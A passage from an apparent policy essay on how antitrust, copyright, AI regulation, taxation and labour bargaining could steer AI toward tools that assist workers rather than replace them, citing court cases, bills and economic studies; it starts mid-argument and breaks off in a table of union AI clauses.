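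Recent competition cases have partly followed the AT&T precedent. In September 2025 a federal judge who had ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search declined to break up the company. He ordered it to share some of its search data with rivals and barred exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and its AI assistant. Google appealed. A forced licence for AI models would achieve less than the AT&T licence did in 1956, because developers can already download many capable models for free.

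A concentrated industry may also fund research that a competitive one could not afford. Bell Laboratories invented the transistor because a protected monopoly had steady profits to spend on basic science. Training a leading AI model likewise costs far more than a start-up can raise without a large partner. Lee and colleagues found that carmakers with larger market shares patented more emission technology. AI companies would have less reason to build new models if the government forced them to share each one with rivals. The 1956 decree limited this problem by making only existing patents free and letting Bell charge reasonable fees for later ones.

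This is a good argument against forced sharing of future models, but it is weaker against blocking an acquisition or an exclusive contract, neither of which pays for a training run. The case for using antitrust to steer AI is weaker where it assumes that new competitors would choose a different direction. They sell to the same employers, who face the same wages and taxes. Mechanize, for example, is a start-up that wants to automate all work. Competition policy would probably produce a wider variety of AI products, some of them pro-worker, but governments would still need other tools to make those products profitable.

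### Who owns what workers know

A company can record how its best employees work, train software on the recordings, and then need fewer employees. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "expertise theft" and propose legal rights over what workers know and create. They compare today's situation with the Napster years, when people copied music online faster than the law could respond. They reject the idea that creators should receive nothing when a machine learns to compete with them, though they do not claim that all AI training is theft.

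Suppose a hospital wants to train software on recordings of examinations by its ten sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans. The software would save the hospital $1 million, and the sonographers would lose $600,000 in pay. If the hospital owns the recordings, it goes ahead and keeps the $1 million. If it needs the sonographers' consent, it can pay them $800,000 and both sides gain. But if the software would save only $400,000, no payment would benefit both sides, so the hospital drops the project. A right of consent would therefore stop automation that takes a lot from workers and adds little output, while letting more productive automation proceed with compensation.

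The example depends on the sonographers bargaining together. A software company might need recordings from only 50 of the country's tens of thousands of sonographers. Each sonographer knows that others will sell, so refusing protects nobody's job, and those who are asked accept a few hundred dollars for data that will lower everyone's pay. An individual right would then be worth very little. Songwriters solved a similar problem with collecting societies, which license their work jointly, and sonographers could do the same.

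A right of consent would also raise the cost of tools that help workers. Developing the guide for rural nurses requires recordings of expert examinations, just as developing the automatic system does. If the price is the same for every use, it makes AI more expensive without steering developers toward tools that help workers. A society of sonographers could charge the guide's developer little and the automatic system's developer a lot, but it might prefer to refuse both, because nurses using the guide would also compete with its members. A high price also favours large companies, which can afford it, over universities and small developers.

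### What copyright courts have decided

Existing copyright law would do little for the sonographers. It protects how a person expresses something, not the skill, method or facts behind it. In the United States, employers normally own the copyright in work that employees produce as part of their jobs.

Writers and artists have a stronger claim, and American courts have judged it under fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original, among other things. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. That same month Vince Chhabria, another federal judge in California, ruled for Meta because the writers who sued had offered too little evidence of lost sales. He added that such copying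 would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing books. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and the court gave final approval in July 2026.

In September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from its competitor Westlaw. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) explains that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI, so the question of whether developers may train generative AI on copyrighted work remains open. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance.

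These rulings already have a small effect on the direction of AI development. A company takes a bigger legal risk if it copies a work to build a direct substitute for it than if it copies the work for another purpose. That resembles what Acemoglu and colleagues want for workers, but it depends on a market for the original work, which a sonographer's technique does not have. The $1.5 billion payment had less influence because it was for piracy, not training, so a company can avoid the same penalty by buying one copy of each book.

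A 2019 EU directive lets commercial developers copy published works to analyse them unless the owner has opted out. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed the rights of songwriters whose lyrics its models could reproduce.

### AI laws that affect what companies build

Many recent AI laws require companies to describe the risks of their systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, though Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Audits may make developers more careful about dangerous abilities, but a company could comply with all three laws and still build only software that replaces people rather than assisting them.

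Some narrower laws do affect which AI products companies sell. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from providing therapy through AI, but let licensed therapists use AI for notes and other support. This ended the legal market there for AI therapists while preserving the one for therapists' tools. As a result, some people who cannot afford a therapist lose a cheap alternative, or turn to a general chatbot not designed for therapy. A California law in force since 2025 requires a doctor or another qualified professional to make any decision by a health insurer to refuse care as medically unnecessary, so insurers have less reason to buy software that decides alone.

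The European Union's AI Act combines all these methods. Since February 2025 it has banned a few uses, such as most systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools. Makers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and follow a policy on copyright. For "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit and exam marking, developers must design systems so that a person can understand, overrule and stop them. That rule gives developers a reason to build for a human user, though an employer can still leave that person time for only a cursory check. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. Powell and Jung cite the package containing this proposal as a sign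 that Europe now puts the growth of its AI industry ahead of regulation.

The United States has no general federal AI law, but older agencies influence products in their own fields. The FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist's interpretation two years before it authorised the software that guides nurses. The agency assesses whether a device is safe and effective, and that test does not distinguish a tool for nurses from a replacement for doctors.

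### The dispute over state laws

American technology companies and many Republicans argue that fifty different sets of state AI rules would burden developers, and they want federal law to override them (preemption). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes attempts to do this without a statute. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws.

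The pressure may have had an effect anyway. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was one of the few American laws whose duties affected how AI systems are designed. It required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and lending to take care to avoid discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements."

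Congress has since moved toward a narrower override of state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper, in *US Federal*, expected the draft to spare laws of general application and rules on how companies use AI after release, such as those for companion chatbots. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because of the override. An advocate quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

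Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out its terms. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the duties grow with a developer's revenue and spending. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside experts to assess their models continuously. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying a suspension. A company with $5 billion in revenue, the minimum for the top tier, would lose about 7 percent of that revenue by paying the smaller fine every day for a year, a more credible threat than most state penalties.

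The bill would stop states from adding their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on catastrophic risk, and is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and set terms for their own purchases. Most of the state rules that steer AI would probably survive, including Illinois's ban on AI therapy. This would depend on how courts read the word "developer", because the company that builds an AI therapist may also offer it to patients.

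Neither override had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act had gone to House committees in July, and on 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), which improves the prospects of that version.

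The Clean Air Act offers a compromise between a single national standard and separate state rules. Federal law overrode the states' emission rules but allowed a waiver for California, where manufacturers learned to make catalytic converters before they had to supply the whole country. Carmakers preferred a national standard, but because only California was exempt, they had to design for two sets of rules instead of fifty. A similar waiver for AI would let one large state try out a demanding rule, such as a requirement that diagnostic software work when nurses use it, while developers faced a single standard elsewhere.

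## Taxes on labour, machines and AI use

A tax changes what each technology costs but, unlike a ban or a standard, leaves the choice to the company. Every tax system influences that choice, even if nobody designed it to, because employers compare workers and machines at prices that include tax.

### A clerk and a machine after tax

Suppose a clerk will work for $42,000 a year after tax, but not for less. Taxes take 30 percent of what her employer spends on her pay, so she costs $60,000. A machine that does the same work costs $150,000 and loses a quarter of its value each year, and its owners need a 5 percent return after tax. That comes to $45,000 a year, plus about $250 in tax under current American law. Without taxes, the clerk would be $3,000 a year cheaper than the machine, but with them the employer saves almost $15,000 a year by buying the machine.

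Whether the country loses depends on what the clerk does next. If she leaves paid work, the government loses almost $18,000 a year in tax, about $3,000 more than the employer gains. If she finds another job at the same pay, the machine has freed $60,000 worth of labour for another employer, and the country is richer. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* makes this second point about supermarket cashiers, who can do other useful work once customers scan their own groceries. The argument that taxes cause too much automation therefore depends on displaced workers staying jobless or working less.

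### How heavily the United States taxes each

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that taxes took 25.5 to 33.5 percent of the cost of labour in the 2010s. Taxes on the return from equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. About half of that fall came from more generous depreciation allowances, the rules on how quickly a company may deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable profit. A company that deducts the whole cost at once pays less tax now and more later, which works like an interest-free loan.

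Congress made immediate deduction permanent for most equipment and software in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) calculates the share of the return on a new corporate investment that goes to tax over its lifetime:

| Corporate investment | Before the 2025 law | After the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Off-the-shelf software | 20.2 percent | 1.8 percent |
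| Custom software | 13.3 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Research and development | −28.5 percent | −47.2 percent |
| Training specific to the company | 1.9 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Commercial and health care buildings | 22.2 percent | 22.1 percent |

A negative rate is a subsidy. These figures come from a different method than Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's series, so they do not extend it, but they confirm that equipment and software are now taxed very little.

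The gap between 30 percent and 3.3 percent is smaller than it looks, because a tax on labour applies to all of the clerk's pay, while a tax on capital applies only to the investors' return. The *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) define the rate as

t = (ρ − s) / ρ

where ρ is the return the investment must earn before tax and s is the return savers require after tax. With s at 5 percent, a tax rate of 30 percent raises ρ to about 7.1 percent. The machine's annual cost rises by only about $3,000, and it still beats the clerk. If the government instead cut the tax on her pay to 3.3 percent, she would cost about $43,400 and keep her job.

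Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose taxing hiring and training workers at the same marginal rate as investing in equipment or software. American employers can already deduct training as quickly as software, so the remaining gap comes mainly from taxes on pay. Closing it by cutting those taxes would help workers more than raising taxes on equipment and software, but taxes on pay supply most federal revenue, and the government would have to replace the lost money.

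Economists also disagree about how far American tax rates are from ideal. In Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's model, a government should tax most lightly whatever shrinks most when taxed. They assumed that savers and workers respond about equally to taxes, and calculated ideal rates of 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital. Moving to those rates would raise employment by 4 percent and the labour share by 0.8 percentage points. Welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of 0.38 percent of consumption, partly because people who work more give up free time.

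In the discussion published with the paper, the economist Robert Hall suggested that if investors supplied unlimited capital at the going return, the ideal tax on capital would be around 10 percent, about what the paper estimates the United States charged in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that a single company can attract capital easily, but a whole country's savings respond much less. Restrepo added that the employment gains remained when savings were assumed to respond more strongly. The evidence that taxes favour automation is also specific to the United States. *Automation and Taxation* (2021), which covers 19 European Union countries from 1995 to 2016, found no sign that tax changes had driven excessive automation there.

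### What each proposal would tax

The proposals would tax different things, so they would affect a choice between two AI products differently. The table shows how each would apply to the automatic scan reader and the software that guides a nurse through an ultrasound.

| Proposal | What the government taxes | Likely effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | Labour less, or equipment and software more | Favours the guide, which needs a nurse |
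| Robot or automation tax | Machines and software that take over people's tasks | Favours the guide, if officials can tell the two apart |
| Token tax | The amount of AI use, or the price paid for it | Raises the cost of both |
| Compute tax | AI chips or computing time | Raises the cost of both |
| Higher taxes on profits or capital gains | Owners' gains, whatever the company sells | Little effect |

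Tokens are the small pieces of text, image or sound that an AI model processes, and developers often charge customers by the token. A token tax could steer hospitals toward the wrong product. The image reader analyses a set of images once, while the guide may have to follow a nurse for twenty minutes and answer questions. If the guide uses more tokens, it is taxed more, even though it is the product that keeps a person at work.

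A profit tax does little to change what companies build, so it is better suited to sharing the proceeds. If a developer would earn $100 million from the reader and $80 million from the guide, a 30 percent tax reduces those profits to $70 million and $56 million, and the developer still prefers the reader.

### Why economists usually advise against taxing machines

In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government with a full set of taxes on what people earn and buy should not tax the inputs companies use. A tax on machines makes companies produce less from the same resources, so the government has less to redistribute.

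The result fails when the government cannot single out the people who lose. An income tax, for example, treats the translator and the bookkeeper alike. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, 2022) models people who choose an occupation when young and cannot change it later. In the model, robots push down pay in routine work. A robot tax supports that pay, so the government can redistribute less through income taxes that discourage work. The tax should last only until today's routine workers retire, because younger people can choose other occupations.

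In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning reached a similar conclusion with a more general model and put the best tax at 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. They also found that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality grows. On the clerk's machine, 3.7 percent is $5,550, which the employer would recover in less than five months. A tax of this size prevents only the purchase of robots that barely pay for themselves.

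Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, who aim to raise employment rather than redistribute income, reach a larger figure. They estimate that the best automation tax is about 10 percent if other taxes stay at their 2010s levels. Companies would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10 percent. Employment would rise by 1.1 percent and the labour share by 1.9 percentage points.

If a machine would save the clerk's employer only $100 a year, stopping the purchase costs the employer that $100 but preserves $18,000 a year in tax revenue, provided the clerk would otherwise have left work. A general tax on equipment would be worse because it would also hit machines in tasks that machines should do, such as harvesting grain. Employment rises more in the model if the government cuts the general tax on capital slightly while taxing automation at 13 percent.

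If the government could set ideal taxes on labour and capital, this reason for an automation tax would disappear. Another reason would remain, because companies also choose what to invent. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo find that when work on automation displaces inventions that help workers more, a government should redirect research even if its other taxes are ideal.

### Defining a robot or a token

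An automation tax needs a legal definition of automation. Marwala (2018) argued in *On Robot Revolution and Taxation* that robots are hard to define, and concluded that taxing them amounts to raising corporate tax. The economist Lawrence Katz, commenting on Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's paper, pointed out that American tax law distinguishes buildings, equipment and software, but not the tasks they affect. Software that reads scans and software that guides nurses therefore fall into the same category.

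Companies would also relabel their purchases to avoid an automation tax. Eric Zwick, another commentator, was more confident that the tax would create work for accountants than for anyone else. He noted that consultants, who have their own professional society, already help companies reclassify parts of new buildings as equipment so that they can deduct the cost sooner.

Tokens are easier to count, but a tax on them is easy to avoid. Developers decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could halve a per-token tax by fitting twice as much text into each one. A company that runs an open model on its own computers would avoid a tax on token sales because it buys none. A tax based on price would encourage sellers to bundle AI with other software and assign little of the price to the AI. A compute tax avoids some of these problems because data centres are large and easy to find, but owners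 can build new ones in another country.

Foreign competition is a broader problem for taxes on machines. Katz cites a French study in which automation increased employment, even for less-skilled workers, in industries that faced international competition, but not in other industries. A French car factory that doesn't automate may lose its orders to a foreign one that does. This risk is smaller for hospitals and schools, which serve people nearby.

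A tax may also delay tools whose benefits appear late. Katz gives the example of driverless lorries, which might at first replace drivers and save little money, so officials would tax them. But they could eventually make long-distance transport cheap and fast enough for perishable food to reach new markets, which would create local delivery jobs. Katz thought it might be more practical to subsidise the wages of workers at risk. Like a tax, a subsidy would make the worker cheaper than the machine, but it wouldn't require anyone to define a robot.

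### What happened when governments changed the price of machines

In 2018 South Korea, which had more industrial robots per worker than any other country, cut a tax credit for automation equipment. According to The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot* (2025), the credit fell from 3 to 1 percent of the investment for large companies and from 5 to 3 percent for mid-sized ones, while small companies kept 7 percent. ITIF, which opposes robot taxes, reports a cut from 7 to 3 percent for large companies. By either account, the government reduced a subsidy, which raises the cost of a robot as a small tax would.

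Korean industries then reduced robot installations by 28 percent relative to their Japanese counterparts, ITIF reports. This is a surprisingly large response to a price change of a few percent. Some companies may have hurried to buy robots before the cut, which would exaggerate the fall afterwards.

*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) found that the companies affected increased employment. Those with easy access to finance bought fewer robots, hired more people and invested more productively, which suggests that the credit had encouraged wasteful automation. Companies short of money invested less. ITIF describes the average effect on employment as statistically insignificant, with hiring limited to the companies that had money. The Korean case is therefore good evidence that taxes affect how many robots companies buy, but weaker evidence that they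 create jobs. It does not show whether robot makers began to design different machines.

American evidence on cheaper machines suggests the opposite. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2020) compared counties whose industries gained more from accelerated depreciation with counties that gained less. Investment was 3.3 percent higher and employment 2 percent higher in the counties that gained more, while wages did not change. In another study that Zwick cites, companies that bought more equipment because of the tax break employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones.

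The two sets of results are compatible. Accelerated depreciation covers almost all equipment, including delivery vans and machine tools that need operators, and a company that expands needs more staff. Korea's credit was aimed at equipment that raises productivity, including robots. Even for robots, the effect on total employment is uncertain. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a review of earlier research, found that 36 percent of robot studies supported a positive effect on net employment and 21 percent a negative one. That weakens the case for a robot tax as a way to reduce unemployment. But Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles argue for the tax because they say robots lower the pay of the workers they compete with, and these employment findings don't settle whether that is true.

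### Token taxes if AI can do most work

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares these taxes and other policies for a future in which AI can do every economically valuable task better than people. It finds the token tax least effective at reducing inequality.

Their model divides production into physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI software can supply. Production needs both, since instructions produce nothing without a machine to carry them out. Software is easy to copy, so it becomes abundant, while chips and robots take time and materials to build. Income goes to the scarcer input, so almost all of it eventually goes to the owners of physical capital, and the share earned by AI software falls toward zero.

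An invented example shows the effect on tax revenue. Suppose the economy produces 100, of which AI software earns 10 and physical capital 30. A 20 percent tax on AI software's earnings raises 2, or 2 percent of income. Later the economy produces 1,000, of which software still earns 10 and physical capital earns 980. The same tax now raises only 0.2 percent of income, while a 20 percent tax on physical capital's earnings would raise 196, or 19.6 percent. Growiec and colleagues therefore prefer to tax capital, including chips and robots, and distribute the revenue equally, or to give everyone a share of the capital.

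The same decline happens in their model if AI never learns to do some essential tasks, because people who can do them are then scarce and earn more. In the short run, a token tax can reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general.

The conclusion depends on AI software becoming cheap. Growiec and colleagues assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes and leave market power out of their model. If one company controlled the best AI model and could keep rivals out, it could keep charging a high price. However, a profit tax would reach that income more directly than a token tax.

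Growiec and colleagues also treat the token tax as a percentage of what AI services earn. A fixed charge per token would instead grow relative to the price as prices fell. A charge of $1 per million tokens would add 10% to a price of $10 per million. If the price fell to 10 cents, the charge would be ten times the price. It would still raise money, but it would also discourage many useful applications that cost almost nothing to run.

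### Where the proposals stood in late 2026

American tax policy had moved away from all of these proposals by making the immediate deduction for equipment and software permanent. Economists and, less predictably, AI companies supported new taxes. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in 2025 that the response to AI would involve taxes "on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies." According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI's April 2026 proposals included higher taxes on top capital gains and on lasting profits from AI, taxes related to automated labour, and incentives for companies that keep and train workers.

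Most of those ideas would raise money without changing which products companies develop. Taxes on automated labour and rewards for keeping workers would influence those choices, but OpenAI called its proposals exploratory, and a law would need the definitions that Katz and Marwala found difficult. Taxing labour and machines at equal rates would avoid that problem, but Congress would have to either reverse a tax break it has just made permanent or cut taxes on pay and replace the lost revenue.

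## Labour protections, bargaining and workplace norms

A cut in taxes on pay makes workers cheaper to employ without reducing their take-home pay. Most labour laws, such as minimum wages, overtime pay and severance rules, give workers more money or security but raise the cost of employing them. Workers can also gain a say in their employer's decisions through a union contract, seats on the company's board or an elected works council. Norms are shared expectations that people mostly follow without a legal duty to do so, such as the expectation that a novel with a person's name on the cover was written by a person.

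A union or works council can bargain over machines and so has at least a chance of changing what the employer buys or builds, whereas a wage law leaves that choice to the employer.

### When higher wages speed up automation

Suppose a hospital pays $22 an hour, taxes included, for a porter who carries samples between wards. A delivery robot would do the same work for $24 an hour, so the hospital keeps the porter. If a new minimum wage raises the porter's cost to $26, the hospital saves $2 an hour by buying the robot. The robot's cost therefore limits how much a wage law alone can raise the porter's pay.

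From 1942 to 1964 the Bracero programme let Mexican farm workers take seasonal jobs in the United States, and at its height almost half a million came each year. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations ended it because they believed it held down the pay of American farm workers. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) uses records of how many braceros each state employed to compare states that relied on them, such as California and Texas, with the others. For a state where braceros had been 30 percent of the seasonal workforce, the paper's model predicts that farm wages would rise 12 percent after the programme ended if farmers could not change how they farmed, and 3 percent if they could only buy more of the equipment they already used. In fact, wages in the heavily affected states rose no faster than elsewhere, and American workers did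 not take more of the jobs.

Tomato harvesting machines had been on the market since the late 1950s and roughly doubled what one worker could pick, but few growers had bought them. California's growers switched almost at once when the braceros left. Adoption did not jump similarly in Ohio, which the change did not affect. No comparable machine existed for lettuce, strawberries or asparagus, and production of most such crops fell.

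An earlier shock, the Mississippi flood of 1927, had a similar effect. The river broke its levees and covered 26,000 square miles. White planters controlled many of the relief camps, where guards forced Black families to work and beat people who tried to leave, and many of those families later moved away for good. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu 2013) compares flooded and unflooded parts of 163 Southern counties. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by 14 percent in flooded areas relative to the rest. By 1940 farm machinery there was worth about 80 percent more, or about 45 percent more after allowing for soil, terrain and distance from the river. Unflooded land along other Southern rivers did not change in this way, so the flooded farms probably would not have modernised without the flood.

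The planters bought machines that farmers elsewhere already used. Hornbeck and Naidu think the flood was too small to prompt new inventions, and they had no county wage data to show whether the workers who stayed earned more. Both episodes are therefore evidence about the adoption of existing technology. They also involve a shortage of workers, which is not quite the same as a wage set by law.

*Induced Automation* (2021), by Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous, Morten Olsen and Carlo Zanella, uses patents to study how wages affect invention by machinery makers. It applies the method of the carmaker study, but estimates each company's exposure to its customers' wages instead of to fuel prices. A 1 percent rise in the pay of low-skilled workers led to between 2 and 5 percent more automation patents, a stronger response than carmakers had to fuel prices. Higher pay for skilled workers tended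 to reduce automation patents, probably because skilled workers run the machines. When Germany loosened its labour market in the early 2000s, foreign companies that depended more on German customers produced fewer automation inventions.

Grace Lordan and David Neumark, in *People versus Machines* (2018), followed American workers from 1980 to 2015 and found that higher minimum wages reduced the share of low-skilled employment in jobs that machines could do. Some workers in those jobs became unemployed or moved to worse jobs.

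### When higher wages make workers more productive

Now suppose the hospital's robot costs $30 an hour. At the new wage of $26 the hospital keeps the porter, and has a reason to get $26 worth of work from each hour, perhaps by planning the rounds better or training him to do simple checks on equipment. The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck called rules like these "beneficial constraints", because they stop companies from making money the cheap and easy way and push them toward skilled work. Better pay also makes people less likely to quit, so an employer who trains them is more likely to benefit.

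*Raising the Standard* (2017), by Rebecca Riley and Chiara Rosazza Bondibene, compared British companies that the national minimum wage affected more and less. The more affected companies raised output per worker without cutting staff or replacing them with equipment, seemingly through better organisation, training or effort. Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015. Christian Dustmann and colleagues found that pay rose, total employment did not fall, and low-paid workers moved toward larger and more productive employers.

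Either outcome is possible for the porter, depending on the price of the robot. If the cheapest substitute costs far more than the worker, a higher wage pushes the employer to make better use of her. If it costs only slightly more, the same rise leads the employer to buy it. AI is lowering the price of substitutes quickly for office tasks such as answering customers' questions, but much more slowly for physical tasks such as washing a patient or cleaning a stairwell. Raising a minimum wage that covers all these jobs is therefore a fairly safe way to increase pay for carers and cleaners, but a riskier one for call-centre staff.

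Dismissal rules protect people who already have a job. If laying off a clerk costs $30,000 in severance and the software that replaces her saves $5,000 a year, the employer needs six years to recover the money, so it will probably keep her until she retires and then leave the job unfilled. Something similar happened in Germany between 1994 and 2014. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth et al., 2021) found that manufacturing workers whose industries installed robots mostly stayed with their employer, often in a new occupation, and that the lost factory jobs were ones young people would otherwise have entered. Dismissal rules may explain part of this, though German unions and apprenticeships also make it worth keeping experienced staff.

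### The longshore agreement of 1960

West Coast dockers won protections against mechanization through bargaining that a wage law could not have provided. For decades their union, the ILWU, had enforced rules that limited the weight of each load and required more men than many jobs needed. In October 1960 it signed a Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the shipping companies and gave up most of those rules. In return, the employers agreed to pay about $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund for the workers. A docker who retired at 65 after 25 years' service received $7,920. Dockers with full union registration could not lose their jobs because of the new methods, and if those methods left them short of work, the fund would make up their pay to a weekly minimum.

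Output per hour, which had barely moved in the 1950s, rose by around 40 percent in five years, according to Marc Levinson's history of the shipping container, *The Box* (2006). At first most of the gain came from heavier loads and smaller gangs. Harry Bridges, the union's president, complained that employers were using the agreement to work men harder, and he demanded that they bring in machines. Trade was growing, so the employers never had to pay out the wage guarantee. The guarantee did not cover casual workers or men without full registration.

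Workers received compensation in exchange for letting employers speed up the work. The union had almost no influence on the technology, apart from Bridges pressing for machines to take over the heaviest lifting, because shipping companies had already designed the container. The bargain weakened as containers cut the number of men each ship needed, and in 1971 the West Coast dockers went on strike for more than four months in two stages.

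The agreement still shows why a union may welcome automation if its members are well compensated. As with the sonographers' recordings, when a machine saves employers more than workers lose, employers can afford to compensate the workers, but they will do so only if the union can make them pay. Dockers could, because a strike at a few ports can stop much of a continent's trade.

### Workers on German boards

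German law gives workers a formal role in the management of many companies. In some, employee representatives hold a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Economists have long worried that this power would discourage investment because workers could demand higher pay once the owners had invested, the same hold-up problem that vaccine makers faced.

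*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, used a change in the law to test this. Stock companies founded after 10 August 1994 no longer had to reserve board seats for workers, while slightly older ones still did. Companies founded just before and just after that date should otherwise be alike. Those with workers on the board invested more, used more capital per worker, outsourced less and employed somewhat more skilled staff. Their pay was no higher, and profits showed no clear difference.

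The result weakens the main objection to giving workers a voice, but it offers only modest support for the hope that worker directors will raise the labour share. It also does not show which machines the companies bought. Employees with a third of the votes cannot overrule the owners, so they probably have influence mainly through what they know and what they can persuade managers to try.

Works councils, which employees elect in individual workplaces, have more direct power over particular tools. A German employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and if the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration panel decides. Since 2021 a council that has to assess an AI system can also call in an expert at the employer's expense. Without one, a council of nurses could rarely judge whether a new documentation system also scores how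 fast each nurse works.

### Workers as designers in Scandinavia and at Lucas Aerospace

Norwegian metalworkers went further and tried to influence computer systems before managers had chosen them. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard helped their union study the planning and control systems that employers were starting to install. Local unions then negotiated technology agreements, and a national one followed in 1975. Employers had to tell workers about planned systems early and in plain language, and workers could elect a "data steward" to monitor them. The agreements gave workers information and a chance to object, but in practice the stewards mostly reacted to systems that managers had already picked from a supplier's catalogue and that suppliers had designed for managers.

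Scandinavian researchers concluded that workers needed tools of their own. In the UTOPIA project of the early 1980s, Nordic graphic workers' unions and computer scientists developed software for laying out newspaper pages, aiming to keep page design in typographers' hands. Long before anyone wrote the program, typographers tested cardboard and plywood mock-ups by acting out a day's work, and corrected them as they went. Another group worked with Norwegian nurses on software for the daily routine of a hospital ward.

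In these projects workers changed the technology, at least on a small scale. A Stockholm newspaper tested the page-layout system, but the system never succeeded commercially, and desktop publishing soon displaced typographers' work. Participatory design lasted longer as a method. Many software developers now test early versions on users, though usually to make the product easier to use, without giving users a say in whether their employer buys it.

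The workers of Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft parts that depended heavily on military orders, also wanted to choose what the company made. Facing job cuts, shop stewards from its factories asked colleagues what else they could make with their skills and machines. In January 1976 they presented a plan with around 150 ideas, including kidney dialysis machines, heat pumps and a vehicle that could run on both roads and rails. Management rejected it and insisted on staying in aerospace. The stewards and sympathetic engineers built some prototypes, but the company never adopted the plan and kept cutting jobs.

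Several of the ideas were sound, and heat pumps and hybrid engines later became large industries. Nobody tested whether Lucas could have made them profitably in 1976, when it would have had to find new customers. The workers at Lucas had a plan for the technology but could not make the company invest in it. The dockers could stop work, but they had little interest in redesigning the port. British Labour ministers praised the Lucas plan but did not offer to buy the dialysis machines or make government support for Lucas conditional on building them. Either step might have given the stewards the leverage they lacked.

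### AI clauses in union contracts

American unions have recently won the most specific limits on AI. The screenwriters' 2023 agreement, which ended a 148-day strike (DLA Piper's summary), requires studios to tell writers when material they hand over came from AI and prohibits studios from forcing writers to use AI (The A.V. Club, *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*). The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* sets out the renewal, and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) summarises the actors' tentative agreement. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts won their terms after a three-day strike in October 2024.

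| Workers and term | What employers must do | What they may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters, May 2026 to May 2030 | Keep the 2023 protections; notify the union if they license scripts to train commercial AI, and discuss it on request | License the scripts without extra pay for writers |
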